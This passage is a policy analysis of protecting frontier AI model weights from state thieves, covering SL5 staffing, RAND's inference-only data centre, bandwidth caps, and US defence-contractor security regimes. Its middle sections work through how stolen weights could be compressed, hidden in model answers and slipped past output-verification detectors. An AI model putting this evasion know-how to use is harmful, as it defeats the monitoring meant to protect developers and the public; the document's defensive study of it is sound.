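Most of the inventions SL5 still needs are in the second column. Five developers with the same requirements would also give a chip maker more reason to meet them than one would. The third column is mostly labour and construction, and a merger would save money there only if it reduced the number of sites or the amount of work.

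The standard requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. If that means day and night, one zone needs 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. At one zone per building, five developers with two data centres and one office each would have 15 zones and need 126 such people. A merged project would still need 126 if it kept all 15 buildings, but 42 if it closed ten of them.

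Nevo gives only a rough construction cost for full-scale SL5 facilities, "tens of billions" of dollars, and doesn't say how many sites that would buy. If one cost $30 billion, five would cost $150 billion. Much of that would presumably go on chips, power and cooling that the developers would need even without SL5 security. A government choosing between five protected projects and one would need to know how much the protection adds to the price, and neither Nevo nor Thiergart and colleagues give that figure.

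Government-owned sites would allow an arrangement between these two. Several developers could rent separate enclaves in one building, sharing its walls and guards while remaining competitors. They would avoid duplicating much of the expense, and the government could inspect them all in one place. But a corrupt guard or a flaw in the building's shielding could expose several companies' models at once.

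## RAND's secure inference data centre and limits on outgoing data

The SL5 standard slows researchers down mainly because they keep changing the code that runs next to the weights. A site used only for inference, which means running a finished model, avoids most of this delay because the developer can test and sign the serving program once for each release. Nobody debugs training runs or studies the model's internals there, so few people need to enter.

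Inference is also predictable. The computers do little except multiply matrices and send out text, so anything else they do stands out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) counts this predictability and the size of the weights as the defender's two main advantages. The attacker's main advantage is that customers send the model an enormous number of requests, which makes a large flow of data out of the building look normal.

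However, the way companies serve models today can expose the weights more than training does. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that training tends to happen on a few tightly managed clusters, where the weights keep changing. To serve a model, a company puts identical copies on rented machines in many places and leaves them there through millions of requests. A finished model is therefore easier to protect than one in training only if its developer gives up much of the convenience of serving it this way.

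### A building that only answers questions

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes making this trade. The site would be an SL5 facility used only for trained models and designed with attacks by the most advanced states in mind.

RAND would divide the system into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically gain access to the rest. It would also use data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. In a simple arrangement, a question could enter through one diode and its answer could leave through another. An intruder who sent malicious instructions through the first diode would receive nothing back by that route, and the machine that sends answers could not receive commands from the network it sends them to. But the outgoing link could still carry a small piece of the weights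 in place of an answer.

The rules for passing data between the parts would have to be formally verified, which means engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification instead of testing it on examples. Such proofs take a lot of work and are practical mainly for small components, which is a good reason to leave out every feature the site can do without, as RAND proposes. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so it won't rule out a chip revealing data through its power use unless the specification forbids that.

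*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide presentation given in March by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026), gives a better idea of what users would lose. Comer and Young don't name the August design, but they worked on the same problem and made similar choices. Their data centre would be available only intermittently, so users would have to tolerate delays. It would have fixed software, no networking, very few people on site and restrictions on any physical item coming in. Comer and Young think that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre improves security only to a limited extent, and that it is better to start with what users need and remove the rest.

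According to RAND, developers could build these sites today with proven technology. This seems to reverse its 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible for the time being, probably partly because the new site has a much narrower purpose than a whole AI company. RAND's claim also rests on a plan rather than a working building, and it recommends that interested organisations now start on detailed design and prototypes. A prototype that had survived a serious attack by government testers would be far stronger evidence.

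RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. The design doesn't protect the weights during training. RAND's summary contains no figures for cost, staff or the number of users one site could serve, so a government can't tell from it whether it could afford five such sites.

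### How long the weights take to leave

The model's answers have to leave the data centre, so the developer needs to limit how much data goes out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method he used. The SL5 standard puts such a cap at the edge of its weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to base the cap on the model's size, so that removing the weights would take unacceptably long.

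The figures in this example are illustrative. A model has one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in 8 bits, so the weight file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing the file size by the speed of the outgoing link gives the shortest time in which the weights could be stolen over that link. The table also shows how much ordinary text the same link could carry, at about 4 bytes per token.

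| Cap on outgoing data (illustrative) | Text it allows per day | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses the file fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 trillion tokens | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 270 billion tokens | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 2.7 billion tokens | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 270 million tokens | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

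A 1 megabit per second link would let a developer give 2,700 researchers a million tokens each per day. A thief who took over the entire link would need three months to steal the weights, and somebody would notice because the researchers would get nothing during that time. A thief who used only a small part of the link to avoid being noticed would need proportionally longer.

The cap has to apply to the data centre's total outgoing data. If 10,000 servers each have a limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls them all can take a different piece of the one-terabyte file from each and have all of it in 13 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues describe this kind of attack as too fast for people to stop.

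A public service needs far more capacity. If a billion users each receive 1,000 tokens a day, the service sends a trillion tokens, or 4 terabytes, daily. A cap would have to allow about 370 megabits a second on average, and at that rate the weights, at 1 terabyte, could leave in six hours. A cap by itself therefore suits a developer's internal use much better than a mass service.

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, which it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, already include bandwidth controls (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). In its announcement, as copied by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic expected its limits to eventually become low enough that a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before Anthropic detected the thief. Outsiders can't judge this forecast without knowing the rate limits.

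### A smaller file

A thief may be able to compress the weights more than the fourfold assumed in the example. Developers choose compression that keeps a model fast to run, but a thief doesn't need to run the model until he has got it out of the data centre, and he can then spend time and money repairing the damage done by compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes.

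They started with a simple model of a theft. The attacker has already broken into a server and can read the weights. He can send them out only by hiding them in the answers to accounts he controls, and he fails if the developer notices before he has finished. The number of days he needs is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the attacker's chance of success is (1 − p)ᵀ.

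Brown and colleagues roughly fitted the formula to GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assumed that the attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, that up to a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data, and that the daily chance of detection is 0.1%. The table uses the maximum number of accounts and the maximum share of hidden data, and assumes the weights are compressed to one thirty-second of their original size.

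| What the average user receives | Original weights: time and chance of success | Compressed weights: time and chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text a day | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, 99.6% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days, 99% | 4 hours, nearly 100% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours, nearly 100% | 7 minutes, nearly 100% |

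Compression makes the largest difference to a text service, where theft would be likely with it and has almost no chance of success without it. If the service also produces images, compression cuts the time needed for the theft from four months to four days. The kind of content matters even more than compression, since a single image a day lets the thief send out about fifty times as much data as text alone. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate machines from the image and sound generators, so that only its text has to leave the protected servers.

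The percentages assume the thief has already broken in, so the overall chance of theft is lower. They also depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured and that is assumed to stay the same however much data the thief tries to take. If the developer had a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of getting compressed weights out would fall from 83% to 15% for the text service, but only from 99.6% to about 96% for the service with images. Better monitoring therefore helps most where so little data leaves that a theft would already take months.

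The evidence for such heavy compression comes from small models. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it briefly on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. It scored 54.9 on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. When they compressed the model about 28-fold, its score fell to 48.4, so the 32-fold compression in the table would clearly damage a model this small.

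A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter, it scored 48.5 instead of 70.5, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining text. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could be compressed 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test what it could still do. That makes the 160-fold figure too uncertain to plan around. Still, the pattern in those measurements suggests that larger models compress better, which would make frontier models easier to steal.

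Even at the better-supported figure of 1.15 bits per parameter, the illustrative 1-terabyte file would shrink to 144 gigabytes, which could be sent out under a cap of 1 megabit a second in 13 days instead of 93. The developer could restore the original delay by lowering the cap to about 140 kilobits a second, but its staff would then get a seventh as much text.

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences, with mixed results. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which would add little more than a day, at most, to a 13-day theft. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, didn't hold up well either. They found that an attacker could easily recover a usable layer, although recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder.

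They were most hopeful about a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full signature was still readable after further training. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company prove theft by a commercial rival or find out which site had leaked the weights. It would do little against an intelligence service that runs the model in its own data centre, because nobody outside could inspect the weights.

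### Checking the answers

A service with many users has to send out a lot of data, but it can check whether the answers are what the model should have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg and colleagues designed a system in which the developer logs each request, its answer and the seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a random sample of the requests with the same seeds. If it gets different tokens, someone may have altered the answer to carry hidden data.

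Small rounding differences between machines also change some tokens, so an attacker can try to disguise stolen data as these errors. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, this would let the attacker send out less than 0.5% of the data he could otherwise send. If a service sends about 1 terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal a 1-terabyte model rises from about one day to more than 200.

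If checking limited a thief to the same half a per cent of the output of the illustrative service with a billion users, he could extract at most 20 gigabytes of its 4 terabytes a day. He would need 50 days to steal the weights even if he received every answer. If his accounts received only 0.2% of the answers, the share that Brown and colleagues assumed, he would need about 68 years, or roughly ten if he compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each. By this calculation, checking the answers protects a public service far better than any cap its customers would accept.

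But the calculation covers only one route. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the trusted server and the logs are honest, that the attacker can't predict which answers the developer will check, and that he has no physical access or other way to get data out. A state would look for a way around those assumptions before it spent years on hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues present the system as a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 and as a basis for SL5.

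Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to catch attackers who steal weights so slowly that no single answer looks suspicious enough to raise an alarm. A developer that flagged every odd token would soon have many false alarms to investigate. Their method combines weak evidence across many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic stays like the traffic they calibrated it on. A developer that changes its model or serving software may have to recalibrate the method.

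They tested the method on four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method detected every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An alarm built from the 2025 rules missed all of these attacks and flagged all the innocent traffic, though Rinberg and colleagues had let each developer decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

An attacker who knew the seed did much better. When he hid about 0.026 bits in each token, the new method caught him every time on one model. On another model, which made more innocent errors, it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take over 260 trillion tokens, so this is a poor way to steal weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 6,300 words of answers. If the attacker already had a copy of an encrypted disk, such as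 those the SL5 standard uses to move data between sites, that key could be enough to read it.

### Protecting copies on rented machines

Checking a model's answers doesn't stop a thief from reading the weights directly from a machine's memory. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a defence published in June 2026, for rented machines where the developer controls the software but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring computers. Programs that run models normally keep the weights in large, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM scatters the weights and uses the developer's own software to store the information needed to find them.

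Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models protected with CloakLM run at close to normal speed and strongly resist the kinds of copying studied. They cite delays of roughly 10 to 20% for confidential computing, which they want CloakLM to complement rather than replace. CloakLM needs no new hardware, so a developer wouldn't have to wait years for a chip maker to produce it.

The CloakLM paper describes the system's purpose as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A thief who takes over the machine's operating system or firmware can find out where the weights are, and the paper doesn't claim that CloakLM would stop him. CloakLM could make theft harder for a dishonest technician or another customer of the same cloud company. But a state attacker of the kind SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop may well control the operating system, so CloakLM can't turn a rented data centre into the kind of site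 RAND proposes.

### A billion users or a few thousand

A developer with a billion users could not serve them all from the kind of site RAND describes. Its customers expect answers within seconds at any hour, and the developer updates its software often and uses data centres around the world. Even if it accepted all the restrictions, it would still have to send out those 4 terabytes a day.

Compressing the text would help if the cap applied to the compressed text. Rinberg and colleagues found that a compressor adapted to the subject could shrink model-written text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. Asking the model for a shorter version first brought it down to around 3%. At a tenth, the billion users' traffic would be 0.4 terabytes a day, so a thief could send out the illustrative weights in two and a half days. At 3%, it would take a little over eight days. Neither delay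 is much protection, especially since the thief can compress the weights too.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method that sends out far less data. A small model outside the protected site drafts an answer and asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the site. A link of 1 megabit a second could carry such replies for 8.6 billion requests a day, enough for everyone in the example. Among problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, the method corrected 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

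Those figures overstate the method's benefit. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected nearly as many of its mistakes on most of the tests, and on one mathematics competition it did better without the large model's help. The large model also had the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't have for a real customer's question. All the tests had answers that a computer could check, so they provide little evidence about advice or writing. For now, the small model plus ten bits from the large one is a poor substitute for the large model.

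The more useful part of Rinberg and colleagues' proposal is to set tighter limits on data leaving more capable models. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for research, in which the best model stays in the enclave and sends out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models carry out. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on danger rising with capability. If every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, the developer has to guard them all equally tightly.

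A separate service for the most dangerous models would be much easier to run than a guarded service for everyone. If 100,000 approved users each received 10,000 tokens a day, the service would send out about 4 gigabytes of text daily. At that rate, a thief would need at least 250 days to take out the 1-terabyte file, or 36 days if they compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight. If the developer compressed the outgoing text to a tenth of its size and lowered the cap to match, stealing the compressed weights would take about a year. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume a cap close to average use, so users would have to wait at busy times, as Comer and Young already expect in their design.

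The service would protect the dangerous model only if its weights were not also stored on less secure machines. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic could protect Mythos 5 this way only by selling the public a different, weaker model and giving up the income from selling the stronger one widely.

Small guarded services would also weaken one argument for a merger. The SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so five developers with one such site each would need 42 people in total to provide that cover, as many as a merged project would need for five buildings. Each developer would still need a safe place to train its model, which RAND's design doesn't provide.

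## Defence contractors under one security mandate

The closest precedent for a security mandate covering several AI developers is the US defence industry, where the government has imposed security rules on thousands of private companies for decades. The National Industrial Security Program covers classified work, and clauses in defence contracts cover sensitive unclassified data, such as many engineering drawings. A large contractor usually works under both sets of rules and keeps its classified files on separate networks.

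### Secrets on company premises

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program by executive order in January 1993. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs most of it and oversees roughly 10,000 companies with about 12,500 sites.

Before a company can do classified work, it needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a particular job. DCSA then looks at who owns the company, who lends to it and where its revenue comes from. If a foreign owner could control the company, DCSA may require a remedy, such as having a board of cleared US citizens run the business without the owner. The company's top manager, its security officer and the person in charge of insider threats also need their own clearances.

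Each employee who will see classified information fills in a questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and for a top secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Government officials decide who gets a clearance. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

After that, DCSA inspects the site and rates it on a five-level scale from superior to unsatisfactory. If a company leaves serious faults uncorrected, DCSA can suspend or revoke its facility clearance. The company then can't take on new classified work and may lose its existing contracts. Lockheed Martin makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, so it has a strong incentive to satisfy the inspectors.

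But the inspectors don't reach every site. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that DCSA's predecessor had not reviewed about 60% of cleared sites in the 2016 financial year.

Security clearances are also slow. In 2004 Congress told agencies to aim for an average of 60 days on the fastest 90% of applications. By spring 2018 about 725,000 investigations were waiting, and in early 2019 the fastest 90% of top secret clearances took around 15 months on average. The backlog has since shrunk, but in late 2024 the wait was still about eight months. On the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the computing power needed to match a given language model's performance halves in about the same time.

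### Taking contractors' word for it

The government calls its sensitive unclassified data controlled unclassified information (CUI). NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting it on company networks, covering areas such as logins, staff training and responses to break-ins. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) dates the clause imposing these requirements on defence contractors to October 2016, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause let contractors either meet a requirement or write a plan for meeting it, so they could comply before their protections were in place.

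*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes eight years in which the government largely relied on contractors to report on their own security. From 2020, contractors had to send the Department of Defense a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, so a company that met none of them would score −203. The department's own methodology, *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assigns "Low" confidence to any self-assessed score.

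Doubts about compliance were justified. An industry analysis published by Cybersecurity Ventures in about 2019 found no company that met all 110 requirements, and the average company met about 39%. The contractors it covered knew about the clause and wanted to comply, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. In a trade association's survey from the same period, fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause.

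The Pentagon's inspector general found much the same in 2022, when all ten research contractors it reviewed were in violation, according to CSIS. National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024) counts five audits between 2018 and 2023, along with five fraud investigations that the inspector general had supported since 2022. *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the investigators found the companies' statements about their own compliance to be inaccurate. Investigators choose companies they already suspect, so we can't infer from those cases what share of all contractors made false claims. One of the most common faults, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, was the lack of a second login check, which is also how a Russian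 group got into Microsoft's email.

By 2026 compliance had improved, if contractors' own accounts are right. In an industry study reported by MeriTalk, 63% of the companies assessed by an outsider said they passed the first time. These companies had arranged an assessment before most contractors had to, and nearly all of them had paid for help, so the rate across the industry is probably lower. In a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, only two-thirds of the contractors that had submitted scores in 2026 were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate. CyberSheath makes money when contractors worry about compliance, but it is still surprising that a third were less confident than that in scores they had just sent to the Pentagon.

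### What spies took from contractors

The best-known theft, of design data for the F-35 fighter, happened before either SP 800-171 or the contract clause existed. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft's design and electronics in 2007 and 2008, apparently through contractors' networks. They reportedly did not get the most closely guarded files, on flight controls and sensors, because those were on computers with no internet connection. So the stolen data appears to have come from networks outside the classified regime, when the Pentagon was only beginning to work with selected companies on protecting unclassified data.

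Other thieves also went after F-35 data. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping two hackers in China steal data on US military aircraft. Prosecutors said the group took about 65 gigabytes on Boeing's C-17 transport plane and also sought F-35 files. In 2016 someone broke into an Australian engineering company with about 50 employees, several tiers below the lead contractors, and took about 30 gigabytes that included F-35 data. One person ran all of the company's IT, and some systems still had default passwords. US arms-export rules covered part of that data, but neither US security regime sends inspectors to a foreign firm like this.

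The theft of submarine data in January and February 2018 is a better test of the rules for unclassified data, because it came days or weeks after the deadline for meeting all 110 requirements. The Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, including plans for a secret missile project called Sea Dragon and material on submarines' sensors and cryptographic systems. The files were on the contractor's unclassified network, so SP 800-171 applied and the stricter rules for classified data did not. Officials told the newspaper that the files, taken together, might count as classified.

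Nobody has said publicly whether that contractor met the requirements, so it is plausible either that it ignored them or that they were too weak to stop a state. The amount of data stolen also suggests that the size of a weight file may not protect it. At the compression that Brown and colleagues tested, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, less than a quarter of what was stolen from the Navy's contractor.

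The classified regime has had failures too, but often through people. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the B-2 bomber at Northrop, later used classified knowledge to help China design a missile exhaust that was hard to detect. A jury convicted him in 2010, and he received a 32-year sentence. He had left Northrop in 1986, so no inspection of its buildings would have stopped him. (Edward Snowden also worked for a cleared contractor, but the files he took were on an agency's systems, so his case belongs with the government's own record.)

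These cases are too few and too selective to estimate a rate of theft for either regime. But in the network thefts, intruders took enormous quantities of data from the contractors' internet-connected systems, while at least some of the F-35's best-protected files escaped theft because they were not on such a system.

### Outside certification, and its suspension

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to address unreliable self-assessment by contractors, and simplified it after complaints about cost. CMMC adds few requirements and mainly makes contractors prove that they meet existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels. The last column of the table adds the current status, from National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*.

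| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks, as planned | Checks that buyers may demand during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that isn't public | 15 | The company, every year | Self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | For defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years | Self-assessment |
| 3 | Critical CUI that states are likely to target | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | Level 2 self-assessment at most |

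Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside checks at Level 2 were due to follow on 10 November 2026, government checks at Level 3 in November 2027, and full coverage in November 2028.

There were far too few assessors. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 of them need Level 2 certification. GAO found that in December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms with 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment. If certificates last three years, 80,000 companies need about 26,700 assessments a year, so each lead assessor would have to complete 92 a year, or nearly two a week. The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that too many would defeat the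 purpose of the assessments.

The Pentagon's procurement officials weren't ready either. By September 2025, only 267 people had finished its introductory CMMC course, while the office in charge thought about 113,000 should finish it within a year of the programme's start.

Small companies make up roughly three-quarters of the suppliers and complained most about the cost. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first Level 2 certification would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessors. The estimate reasonably excludes the cost of fixing a bad network, since contractors should have met the requirements years ago. According to CSIS, the Small Business Administration puts the total at up to $594,000 with repairs included. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company mentions a quote of just under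 $200,000, or about $40,000 per person.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside checks, four months before they were due to begin. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies away. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that moving to the later phases could cost smaller businesses more than $7 billion a year. She also said that over 100,000 companies needed assessments but there were only about 100 approved assessors, as DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports. The second figure appears to count assessment firms rather than people, but there was a shortage either way.

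Davies set up a task force to report within 60 days, and officials did not rule out cancelling the programme. By 9 September she had more than 1,100 responses from industry. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, as might be expected from companies that would have had to pay for the checks. By late October the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. The companies still have to meet the 110 requirements, but the government checks only a few companies, and the rest once again assess their own compliance.

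### Why some companies complied

The contrast between the two regimes suggests that inspection matters more than the length of the rules. A company can't begin classified work until the government has examined it, whereas a company handling controlled unclassified information (CUI) could sign a contract by promising to comply. The comparison is imperfect because companies in the classified programme also tend to be larger and to hold fewer kinds of sensitive data on a separate network. Still, eight years of written requirements with little inspection produced very poor results.

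The prospect of an outside check seems to have motivated some companies even after the Pentagon withdrew it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells such assessments, were still working towards Level 2 or already had it. They may expect the checks to return. Large contractors also ask their suppliers for certification, whether or not the Pentagon requires it.

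Fear of a fraud case gives companies another reason to comply. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and a sister company, which had worked on Army, missile defence and NASA contracts, would pay $13 million to settle claims that they had billed the government while knowing they had not met its cybersecurity requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege a breach. The government could therefore punish poor security before a spy exploited it. But the alleged failures lasted almost seven years, from January 2018 to October 2024, and a spy could have exploited them during that time.

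The expense of compliance was mainly a problem for companies with little money. A contractor whose costs the government reimburses can pass on some of the expense. One that works at a fixed price has to build it into future bids, and a newcomer may have to pay before it has won any contracts. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that would be forgiven for companies that perform well. The Pentagon offers free training, tools and advice through Project Spectrum. GAO reports that 21,535 companies had signed up by July 2025, more than a tenth of the Pentagon's suppliers, though signing up doesn't show how much a company's security improved.

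Weak security at subcontractors is the hardest part to fix. A machine shop or heat-treatment firm needs detailed drawings to make a part, and Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer in Georgia, told Congress that nobody can neatly remove the sensitive information from them. Some large contractors have responded by demanding Level 2 from suppliers that never see CUI, which wastes assessors' time and small firms' money. Other witnesses proposed shared online workspaces, where a supplier could use sensitive files without building its own secure system. This resembles keeping weights on a few servers and letting people use the model through an interface. Shared workspaces work less well for a machine shop, which still needs some drawings on paper.

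### Five developers in place of 80,000

The small number of AI developers makes a mandate much easier to supervise. If the government assigned 30 CMMC-style assessors to five developers, each developer could have six working there all year, instead of a visit every three years. They would need different skills from CMMC assessors. They would also have to inspect cloud hosts, data-labelling firms and other suppliers, as the Mercor breach showed, but even several hundred suppliers would be far fewer than the 80,000 defence contractors that need CMMC assessments.

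The developers can also afford compliance. The highest official estimate for a small contractor is $594,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, so the complaint about cost that stopped CMMC wouldn't apply, though a complaint about slower research would. The developers also face a far higher standard than most contractors do. SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, RAND's list for SL3 has 262 controls, and SL5 requires buildings and chips that don't exist yet. If 63% of the AI developers passed first time, about two would still fail, and a spy could target either one.

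A security mandate is harder to enforce on frontier developers because they don't depend on government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but they rely on this income far less than Lockheed Martin relies on its government work. A company that earns most of its money from customers outside government could turn down both the government's contracts and the security rules that come with them. Fraud law also has less force against such a company, because it punishes false claims on government money.

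Neither set of contractor rules automatically covers the weights. GAO's definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and that did not come from the government or from work on its behalf. The government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A model that a company trained with its own money for its own customers therefore falls outside both categories. Congress could write a new rule, or the government could put security conditions in a contract so valuable that developers would accept them. Either would take more political effort than adding a clause to a contract that the company already wants.

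The classified regime is harder for AI developers to copy because they rely on foreign staff. Just Security reports that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad, but some of them are now citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that. A developer would still lose researchers it needs if the rule covered everyone who does research. Applying it only to the few dozen people who can reach the weights directly would do much less damage, and waiting eight months for 40 clearances would be inconvenient but manageable. The remaining researchers would still know the algorithmic insights, and some could find a way around the custodians of the weights. DCSA would also have to examine the developers' foreign investors, including Gulf state funds, though small stakes without control over management usually need only light remedies.

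Serving the public over the internet makes a security mandate even harder to meet. The classified programme gets much of its protection from keeping secrets off connected networks, which apparently protected the F-35's flight controls. A developer can do this for some copies of its model, but not for those that serve the public. Since November 2024, Anthropic has offered Claude models on secret-level government systems with Palantir and Amazon, but the classified rules protect only the copies on those systems.

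AI also changes too quickly for the way the Pentagon writes its rules. NIST revised SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the 2020 version. The bodies that train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials once new rules are final. A three-year certificate for an AI developer would soon describe data centres and software the developer had replaced. The government could avoid most of this problem by inspecting continuously, since it would have only five companies to watch, provided it didn't insist on a full rulemaking for each change.

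Punishing a developer would be harder than supervising it. The Pentagon can credibly threaten to drop one machine shop because others can do the work. Yet in July it suspended the checks on all of them rather than lose suppliers "at a time when we need them most". That argument would be much harder to resist if the Pentagon risked losing one of five frontier developers while China was close behind. With several developers, the government could at least shift work to a rival while it forced one company to improve. If it had merged them all into one project run by a contractor, closing that project for bad security would stop the country's frontier work.

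## How the US government has kept its own secrets

Plans for government-run AI security depend on the government's ability to keep a secret from a rival state. Supporters of a merged project often also assume that closing it off from the world would make it safe. The US government's record, starting with the atomic bomb, provides evidence on both points.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

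General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required, and most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford had no idea what they were making. At Los Alamos, censors read the residents' letters, which all went through one post office box. In June 1943 the government asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and nearly all of them complied. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

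This worked against the wartime enemies. Germany never found out how far the Americans had got, and when captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

The secrecy around the US atomic bomb project failed against the Soviet Union, an ally at the time. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence already had reports from agents in Britain, so the silence only confirmed what it knew. Still, a rival government could learn as much from a sudden blackout on AI research as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers.

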